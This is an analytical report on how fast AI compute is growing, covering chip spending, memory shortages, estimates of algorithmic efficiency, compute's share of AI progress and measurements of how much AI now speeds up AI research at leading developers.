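Chip sales grew much faster in 2023, roughly sixfold. Growth shows signs of slowing further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant, and they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

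The same identity gives a rough estimate of what outside finance adds in 2027. The five hyperscalers' capex is due to grow by 39% that year with outside finance, and would grow by about 13% without it. Compute per dollar has improved by 45% a year, before adjusting for inflation. If that continues and chips keep the same share of capex, the compute these companies buy would grow 2.0-fold with outside finance (1.39 × 1.45) and 1.6-fold without it (1.13 × 1.45). The real gap would probably be smaller, because chips would get cheaper if the largest customers had less to spend.

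Purchases also differ from the total stock of working chips. If purchases have grown 2.5-fold a year for some time, the past year's purchases make up 60% of the stock. If spending then stays flat for a year while chips improve by 49%, the stock still grows by 0.6 × 1.49, or 89%. If spending instead falls by half, the stock grows by 45%. A severe fall in investment would therefore slow the growth of compute long before it reduced the amount available.

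### How long a chip stays useful

Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years, but MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025) cites a McKinsey forecast in which companies replace AI chips every four. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $13 billion a year, including the cost of capital, if its computer equipment lasts three years, and about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

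Chips usually become uncompetitive before they break. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, the same money buys five times as much performance after four years and eleven times as much after six. Limited power is another reason to replace old chips. Based on the specifications in Epoch AI's documentation, replacing H100s with Blackwell chips yields about 76% more computing power from the same electricity supply. A company that can't get a bigger grid connection may therefore scrap chips that still work.

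During the chip shortage in the first months of 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI, so owners of older chips could earn more from them than they had expected. Lenders who accept chips as collateral are therefore partly betting on how long the shortage lasts.

While purchases grow quickly, replacing old chips takes up little of the budget, because chips bought six years ago provide only a tiny fraction of today's computing power. If spending levelled off for several years, a growing share of it would go to replacing old machines. Total computing power could still grow, since each new machine would be much faster than the one it replaced, but it would grow far more slowly than it does now.

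### How one developer can outgrow the world

Leading developers' compute bills are growing faster than total chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion in 2025 and plans to spend about $50 billion in 2026.

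Spending on rented compute and the amount of compute it buys can grow at different rates. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electricity use, about 17-fold, because its chips also improved. Higher rental prices reduce the compute that a given budget buys. If Anthropic had to pay 30% more for all its compute, a fourfold rise in spending would buy only 3.1 times as much compute.

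A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's for as long as its share of the total keeps rising. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The rest served other developers, cloud customers, and older uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram.

Investors' money can speed up the leading developer even when the world's supply of chips is fixed, because the developer can rent existing computers. Some other user then has to do without them. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 from the company's AI division for up to $15 billion a year, which did not require any extra chips to be made.

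This source of growth is temporary. Epoch AI considers a case in which the two leaders start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and exceeds 80% after five. If the world total grew only 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have recently, their share would reach 82% after three years and 100% during the fourth.

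After that, the leaders could keep quadrupling their compute every year only if the whole industry quadrupled its compute too. With chips improving by 49% a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold annually (4 / 1.49). Starting from $1 trillion, nearly 1% of world output, it would reach about $7 trillion two years later. Investors could hardly finance that unless AI had already made the world economy grow much faster.

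### Where extra money stops buying extra compute

The two factors in the identity affect each other. A rush of spending can raise prices and reduce what each dollar buys, so more spending doesn't always mean more compute. Suppose factories can make 100 units of a component and customers spend $100 on them, so that each unit costs $1. If investors give the customers another $50 to spend and output can't rise, the price goes up to $1.50 and the customers still get only 100 units.

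Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how the tightest shortage has moved between components. In late 2024 and early 2025, the tightest shortage was in advanced packaging, the step in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins processors and memory closely together. After TSMC expanded its capacity, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the main limit. HBM consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, and four American chip designers took nearly all the supply in the second half of 2025.

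Processors themselves were easier to get. The four designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor production in 2024 and 2025, so they could outbid makers of phones and PCs. More spending can therefore produce more AI compute by taking production capacity from other products. This will work less well as AI's share of that capacity grows.

SK hynix's accounts show that much of the extra money spent on memory became profit. In the third quarter of 2025, the Korean company had revenue of 24.4 trillion won and an operating profit of 11.4 trillion. A year later, SK hynix (2026) reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won and a profit of 83.3 trillion.

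| Trillion won | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 24.4 | 104.6 | 80.2 |
| Operating costs | 13.1 | 21.3 | 8.2 |
| Operating profit | 11.4 | 83.3 | 72.0 |
| Profit margin | 47% | 80% | |

SK hynix's revenue more than quadrupled, but its costs rose by only 63%, so about 90% of the extra revenue became profit. Some of this may reflect a shift to more valuable products, but such a wide gap would be hard to explain without a large rise in prices. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) attributes that quarter's growth in worldwide sales of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, to higher prices after American cloud companies placed extra orders.

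High profits can pay for more factories, so the money is not necessarily lost to AI. Some customers have also offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines. The company plans a large increase in capital spending in 2027, but *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that it will also return about 100 trillion won, or some $75 billion, to shareholders. The company expects the shortage to last until 2030, and managers said on a call that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Sellers have an interest in making their products sound scarce, but 14 customers have supported the claim by signing long-term contracts for over half of the company's output in 2027 and 2028.

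More expensive memory could also slow the improvement in compute per dollar. Epoch AI's price series ends in 2025, before most of the increase in memory prices. Memory made up roughly $31 billion of the $196 billion that buyers spent on AI chips that year. If its price doubled and chip designers passed on the whole increase, chips would cost about 16% more, and a 49% yearly improvement in compute per dollar would shrink to 28%. Designers can limit the increase by using less memory per chip. SK hynix's managers said some customers were choosing shorter memory stacks to build more chips from a limited supply.

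Electricity is cheap compared with the machines it runs. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, electricity for a one-gigawatt site costs about $0.6 billion a year, out of a total yearly cost of $8.5 billion, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by only 7%. AI companies can therefore afford much higher prices for power, but they still have to wait for grid connections, transformers and turbines. These waits have not yet stopped the largest projects from growing. The power capacity of the biggest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

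Skilled workers also take a long time to train. An American electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years, so higher wages at first mostly draw electricians away from other building work.

Local voters can reject a project whatever the company offers. In November 2026, people in several US states voted on local ballot measures to restrict data centres.

A company that loses a vote can build elsewhere, but the move delays the project. Construction takes about two years, so most sites due to open in 2027 are already being built, and the votes should have little effect on compute that year. They could matter more from late 2028, especially if refusals spread to the places with spare electricity.

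### Training, experiments and customers

Only some of the finished computers are used to make AI more capable. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving customers and research and development, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, when research and development had a larger share, most of the research and development compute went to experiments and other research rather than the final training of models for release. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers.

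The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division) had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. That was 38% of the world's working AI compute if chips take three months to install, or 51% if they take six. If all five divided their compute as OpenAI did, between 19% and 26% of the world's total went to their research and development. Final training runs probably used less than half of that.

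The leaders' research budgets can therefore grow much faster or much more slowly than total capex. A developer can move chips from customers to experiments overnight, though it gives up revenue by doing so. When customer demand surges during a chip shortage, the developer is under pressure to move chips from experiments to customers, which can leave researchers with fewer than they had planned for.

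The compute that serves customers still affects capability indirectly. Serving customers brings in revenue that pays for later research, and reasoning models give better answers when they have more compute. Researchers are also becoming heavy users of the models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Running these agents uses chips in the same way as serving customers, but the agents' output goes into the next model.

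## How much of AI progress comes from added computing power

Growth accounting is a method economists use to divide an economy's growth among its causes. In AI, it divides the growth of effective compute between added training compute and better methods:

log growth of effective compute = log growth of efficiency + log growth of training compute

As calculated earlier, added compute supplies 59% of the growth when training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, compute's share falls to 41% (log 5 / log 50), even though compute still grows fivefold.

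Developers get more compute by spending more and by using better chips. If compute per dollar rises 1.4-fold a year, a developer must spend 3.6 times as much each year to increase its compute fivefold. Higher spending then accounts for 47% of the growth in effective compute if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and 33% if it grows tenfold. If compute per dollar instead rises 1.49-fold a year, the current estimate, these shares fall to 45% and 31%. That estimate implies that the cost of a leading training run rises 3.4-fold a year (5 / 1.49), close to the 3.5-fold growth that Epoch AI reports.

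The cost of a leading run has therefore grown much faster than the world's spending on AI chips, which rises by about 68% a year. Developers have made up the difference by using a larger share of the world's chips for a single run and by training for longer. The leading runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Together, these figures give a rough breakdown of the fivefold growth in training compute:

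| Source of growth in training compute | Yearly factor | Share of log growth |
|---|---|---|
| More compute per dollar | 1.49× | 25% |
| More spending on AI chips worldwide | 1.68× | 32% |
| Longer training runs | 1.40× | 21% |
| A larger share of the world's chips in one run | 1.43× | 22% |
| All sources | 5.0× | 100% |

These shares are approximate because the rates come from different periods. But longer training runs and a larger share of the world's chips account for over two-fifths of the growth in training compute, and neither can keep rising for long. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic and the leading runs will reach this limit around 2027. After that, developers will have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

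Uncertainty about the growth of training compute has a fairly small effect on compute's estimated share of AI progress. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that growth runs from fourfold to sixfold a year, which would change the share from 59% to 56% at the low end or 62% at the high end. Epoch AI acknowledges that there is little data on the training compute of closed models after early 2025, so the recent figures are less reliable. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains vary far more, from less than twofold to about sixtyfold.

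### Estimating efficiency from past models

Because researchers cannot observe efficiency directly, they work out how much of the improvement in models added compute can explain and attribute the rest to better methods. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge considers "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for this remainder because he thinks most of it comes from better data.

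The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked at how well each predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles or in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Their starting point was a known relationship between a model's size, its training data and its errors:

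prediction error = a / N^α + b / D^β

N is the number of weights in the network, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods increase the effective values of N and D by a fixed percentage each year, and chose the percentages that best matched the data. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is roughly a threefold gain in efficiency per year.

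At that rate, methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023, while training compute grew about a millionfold. Measured in logarithms, compute supplied 58% of the combined growth. The paper also uses Shapley values to divide the fall in prediction error among its causes. This technique adds the causes in every possible order and averages what each contributes, so the shares sum to 100%. Larger models and more data accounted for 59% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, and 81% from the same 2012 network to GPT-3. Across all comparisons, the paper attributes 60–95% of the gains to scaling.

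The main weakness is that compute and methods improved at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The calculation also assumes that all developers are equally skilled at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could badly bias the result, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. The data cover only pre-training and end in 2023, before reasoning models.

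Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate compute from methods more directly. They put 179 models on a single capability scale using 38 benchmarks, with the same approach that Epoch AI uses for the ECI. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe. Once they knew k, they could calculate how much of each new model's improvement came from a higher b. Their central estimate is a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency.

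This calculation depends heavily on k, because it attributes more of the overall improvement to methods when the benefit of compute is smaller. Only 12 models, all from three generations of Meta's Llama, provided enough information to estimate k. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold yearly gain in efficiency, and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold gain. The calculation also assumes that k never changes, so that a new method helps small and large models equally.

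The same data also give an estimate of compute's share without converting capability into effective compute. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale. With training compute held constant, better methods would have added about 0.3 units a year, or 54% of the total, leaving 46% for compute. On the ECI scale, 0.3 units is about 7 points. The uncertainty is again large, since estimates of progress at fixed compute range from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

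### Why catching up is faster

Some of the highest estimates measure how quickly other developers can reproduce a known level of capability with less compute. For each benchmark score, researchers find the model that reached it with the least training compute so far, then track how this minimum falls as new models appear. The method is simple and needs no assumption about the value of compute.

For models released between 2023 and 2025, the median across score levels is a 16-fold reduction a year in the compute needed to reach a given score, and the weighted average is nearly 60-fold. Individual score levels range from about twofold to 30,000-fold. Some of the extreme results arise because the first model to reach a score used an unusually large amount of compute, which makes the next model appear to be a huge advance in efficiency. Leaving out the two most obvious cases, Llama 3.1-405B and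 Grok 3, lowers the weighted average to 44-fold but doesn't change the median.

Critics also note that newer models may suit the benchmarks better and often use more compute to answer each question. Defenders reply that reasoning is a real improvement in method, and that even the lower results are generally above threefold. Both sides have a point, but catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, because a follower can learn from the leader's published methods and train on its model's outputs. A 16-fold fall in the compute needed to match last year's best model therefore doesn't mean that better methods alone would improve this year's best model as much as 16 times the compute would.

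Anson Ho, who is first author on both papers above, reviewed these estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026. He guessed that the efficiency gain, including post-training, was tenfold per year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. His review also compares two models directly, which avoids most of the statistics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, which came out five years earlier, but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That suggests an efficiency gain of two to five times a year.

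### Methods that work better at large scale

The growth equation treats efficiency and compute as independent, so efficiency gains should continue even if compute stops growing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Their experiments compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, with the LSTM, a design that was common before 2017.

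The researchers first took a small modern Transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains would make the modern Transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure at this scale was only 7.9.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy accuracy target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extended the trend to the amount of compute typical of notable models in 2023 and estimated the following gains:

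| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7× |
| Other changes, similar at every scale | 2.6× |
| All changes together | about 3,360× |

The total improvement is equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain per year from 2012 to 2023. The first two changes, whose benefits grow with compute, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. A researcher with very little compute gained far less from the same changes, perhaps 20-fold in total, which is less than chips improved over a decade.

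Measured efficiency growth depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, need about half as much training compute as ordinary Transformers. Suppose a developer trains such models with more compute every year and invents nothing new. Its models would seem to become 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but would show no efficiency growth compared with ordinary Transformers, because that advantage stays twofold. In growth accounting, the yearly gain over LSTMs would count as an improvement in methods, even though it would end as soon as the developer stopped adding compute.

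Gundlach and colleagues use a historical growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the compute of notable models. Combined with a 2.1-fold yearly gain in efficiency, this means compute accounts for 66% of the growth and methods for 34%. But without the growth in compute, the field would also have lost most of the benefit of the Transformer and of better-balanced training, so the total loss could have been as high as 96% of the progress. Without the new methods, the loss would have been 34%. The two losses add up to 130% because much of the progress needed both.

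These numbers rest on a very long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the LSTM runs used roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute to which the paper extends their results. LSTMs might scale better with more careful tuning. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and everything else developers invented after 2023. In his review, Ho adds that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is a more likely reason than methods that need ever more compute.

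### Better data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with different combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold, and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The newest recipe and newest data together improved it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. This is much less than the product of the separate gains (12 × 3.7 = 44), so here too the gains overlapped.

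Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. Many design changes made large training runs possible by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Experiments with small models don't measure this benefit. They may also exaggerate the value of carefully chosen data, because a small model can't learn as much as a large one and gains more from leaving out bad text.

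Developers can get better data through ingenuity or by spending money. Most of the datasets in this experiment are different selections from the same free archive of web pages, so the 12-fold gain mainly reflects better filtering. Leading developers also buy simulated tasks for reinforcement learning and pay experts to write examples. According to Ho's review, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and Surge AI, which sells data, had over $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. If such purchases improve a model, growth accounting attributes the gain to methods, even though the developer paid for it.

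Data made by other AI models causes a similar problem. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97% of the capability of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT learned from BERT's outputs, so the apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train BERT. When a developer trains a large model mainly to teach smaller ones, the usual accounting attributes some of the gains from its compute spending to better methods.

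Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives an example of how these causes combine. GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, a program called nanochat could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a roughly 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests this might combine a sixfold gain from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software that uses the chips more fully, and eightfold from better data (6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8 = 600). These figures are informed guesses, and Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models. But the example shows that costs can fall greatly without equally large advances in learning algorithms, which supply only a quarter of the gain here on a log scale.

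He also warns against counting the same gain twice. Suppose a developer runs its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed, then adds more chips, and the connections between them slow the whole system to 40%. Engineers fix the problem and get back to 60%, which they might describe as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But anyone who has already counted the new chips at 60% of their theoretical speed would be counting that gain twice.

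### What the estimates imply for compute's share

The table uses the same growth rates with every efficiency estimate: fivefold a year for training compute and 1.49-fold a year for compute per dollar.

| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Share from added compute | Share from higher spending alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 78% | 59% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 68% | 51% |
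| Ho and colleagues, 2024 paper | 3× | 59% | 45% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 paper | 6× | 47% | 36% |
| Ho's review for Epoch AI | 10× | 41% | 31% |
| Catching up, median | 16× | 37% | 28% |
| Catching up, weighted average | about 60× | 28% | 21% |

The rows measure different things, so averaging them would make little sense. The lowest estimate comes from small models, so it excludes any gains that require scale. The two highest describe developers who follow the leaders and benefit from their work. The estimates from threefold to tenfold fit the question best. They suggest that added compute accounts for about half of the growth in effective compute, and that higher spending on training runs accounts for about 30–45% of that growth.

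Those shares probably understate how much progress would be lost if compute stopped growing. Some of the gain from better methods would also disappear, because the methods need scale and researchers would have less compute for experiments. But developers would have a stronger reason to look for methods that work without more compute, and past trends can't show how successful they would be.

### Compute after pre-training

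Reasoning models make it even harder to separate the contribution of compute from that of better methods. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, the improvements came from post-training and from much more compute for reinforcement learning. An estimate that counts only pre-training compute would show no growth in compute and attribute all of the improvement to better methods. Including the compute used for reinforcement learning would attribute some of the improvement to compute, but developers rarely publish that figure.

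Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that the move to reasoning improved results on some benchmarks as much as the Transformer did. One estimate is that it was equivalent to using ten times as much pre-training compute. The equation at the start of this section includes only training compute, so it counts the entire gain as an improvement in methods.

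Part of the gain comes from a better method, because older models couldn't make good use of extra time to think. But somebody pays for the additional compute each time a customer uses the model. A developer short of chips might have to limit how long its models think, and customers would then get less capability than the models showed on benchmarks. Training compute therefore measures only part of what money contributes.

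### The change of pace in 2024

Capability began to grow faster around 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI found this acceleration, described earlier, on three measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions, but several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't prove a sudden break. The data also can't show how much each change in technique contributed, because developers adopted all the changes within the same few months.

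The measure that showed no acceleration was an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of task, which may be why progress didn't speed up. If so, the acceleration may be weaker in areas where developers can't easily generate practice problems and check the answers. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration.

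Since then, the faster trend in the ECI has been nearly straight. Epoch AI based the trend on 13 models that each set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. The choice of dates matters somewhat, because the last ordinary models overlapped with the first reasoning models. GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI counts as an ordinary model, came out in February 2025, five months after the first reasoning models.

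The *Rosetta Stone* paper also found an acceleration, using a method that chooses the date automatically. The best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. The change came five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. The method also isn't very reliable. When Ho and colleagues tested it on simulated data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average.

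With the paper's average value for k, fivefold annual growth in training compute adds about 0.27 units of capability a year (0.168 × ln 5). By this rough estimate, training compute accounted for 77% of progress before April 2024 and 39% afterwards. The values of k from individual Llama generations give shares of 55% to 91% for the earlier period and 28% to 47% for the later one. The share roughly halves in each case because progress almost doubled while the assumed contribution from training compute stayed the same. Some of the remaining progress came from extra compute for reinforcement learning and for answering questions, so the true fall in compute's share was probably smaller.

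The most plausible explanation for the acceleration of AI progress in 2024 is that researchers found a better way to use a stock of chips that had already grown very quickly. Faster growth in chip purchases does not explain it, because the growth of chip sales slowed sharply after 2023, just as AI capabilities began improving faster. The 2023 boom in chip sales may still have helped, since many of those chips came into use in 2024, and reinforcement learning and longer answers need a lot of compute. AI systems were still doing little of the research themselves, so the acceleration is not good evidence of recursive self-improvement.

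## How much AI now speeds up AI research

AI systems did little AI research in 2024, but they now do much of the day-to-day work at some leading developers. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

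This help can be self-reinforcing. A developer gives its newest model to its own researchers, sometimes before customers can use it. The researchers use it to write code, run experiments and analyse the results, so they can test more ideas each month. Some of those ideas lead to better training methods or data, which the developer uses to build the next model. That model is more useful for research, and the cycle repeats.

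Even if each AI model speeds up research on the next, progress does not have to accelerate, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first and later ones take more work. Suppose each new model makes researchers 20% more productive. If the next improvement of the same size requires 10% more work than the last one, it takes about 8% less time. If it requires 30% more work, it takes about 8% more time, even though AI is helping more than before.

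### Labour, chips and ideas

To describe how labour and compute combine in research, economists use a production function, a formula that gives the output for any amount of each input. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one for AI research:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

The left side is how fast the quality of algorithms, A, improves. K is research compute, and L is research labour by people or AI systems. F combines the two into total research effort. The exponent φ sets how much harder improvements become to find as algorithms get better, λ allows for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel, and θ is a constant.

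Researchers who are short of chips can, for example, run their experiments on small models and extrapolate. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well labour can replace compute. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and extra labour can largely make up for missing chips. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour soon becomes useless without more chips. When σ is 1, F takes the Cobb-Douglas form, K^γ × L^(1−γ). Cotra's square-root formula, described earlier, is this form with both exponents equal to one half.

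The table shows how much total research effort rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed, if both inputs matter equally at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour could not more than double research effort.

Whitfill and Wu ask whether algorithms could improve explosively without new chips. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers, so better algorithms let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips. As an invented example, suppose φ is 0.4, λ is 0.8, and labour has an exponent of 0.55 in the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1). If σ is above 1, each doubling of algorithm quality eventually raises its percentage growth rate by about 15%, so progress keeps accelerating. If σ is 1, each doubling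 lowers the growth rate by about 10%, and if σ is below 1, by about a third. In these last two cases, the developer could keep up the pace only by adding chips, so progress would still depend on money.

### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the way companies responded to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have shifted strongly towards compute. The authors collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and fitted

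ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

This gave σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If this estimate is right, labour and compute are close substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop AI systems from speeding up research.

But a result from a tiny model may not hold for a leading one, so Whitfill and Wu also measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. Training runs grew faster than compute prices fell, so the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. This version gave σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

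The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. The companies did not publish how much compute they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio taken from a 2024 news report about OpenAI. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu describe how much developers run besides a model's final training, including experiments at several scales, generating synthetic data and training models they never release. If that work grew faster or slower than training runs, both estimates could be wrong.

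The staff numbers also include people who do no research, and some of the wage figures come from job advertisements. The data end in 2024, before AI systems contributed much labour. Most later calculations assume σ = 1, which lies between the two estimates but is supported by neither.

### How much faster researchers work

Experiments give the most direct evidence of how much AI speeds up work, but they have become harder to run. In early 2025, METR gave experienced software developers real tasks and randomly chose when they could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) later tried to update this result and thought AI probably sped developers up by then, but considered its new data very weak evidence of how much. This was partly because it had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part. It also could not reliably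 measure the time developers spent on each task while running several AI agents at once.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a newer trial in which every participant had AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that better models help more, at least on a task with a clear score. But the trial was a pilot with a single task, and it compared one model with another, so it does not measure the total speed-up from using AI.

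Surveys give higher estimates. The median respondent to an Anthropic staff survey in March 2026 reported a fourfold increase in output. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, on a straightforward reading, such a claim means Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if each technical employee could instead do four hours of work in every hour. That work would include meetings and thinking as well as coding. He thought it very unlikely that AI was that useful.

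People also judge their own speed badly. The developers in METR's early trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them by about as much. METR (2026) reviewed a previous Anthropic survey and found that it had too few respondents and that its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, instead worked from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8. The uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 if coding and other work are somewhat worse or better substitutes (σ from 0.5 to 2), because the amount of code already reflects how researchers responded to the new tools. If faster coding were of little use, they would have moved their time to other work, and the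 amount of code would have grown less.

Code volume may overstate the gain, because AI may write longer programs for the same purpose and researchers may ask for tools they would never have bothered to write by hand. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long, a guess based on the early-2025 trial, the real increase is 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI helping more with routine code than with critical code, and gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. His overall estimate for the second quarter of 2026 is about 2.5.

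That figure measures how much more productive AI makes researchers, which is more than it speeds up research. Greenblatt suggests that the speed of research is roughly proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this formula, if AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive and compute stays the same, research goes 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7, times as fast. To double the speed of research without more compute, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive.

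### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR started from the speed at which models improved and worked back to how much of any change AI caused. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, mainly for data analysis.

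METR described its access to internal data as unprecedented, but Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

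The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how quickly they rose afterward. Growth was 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes nearly as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in two.

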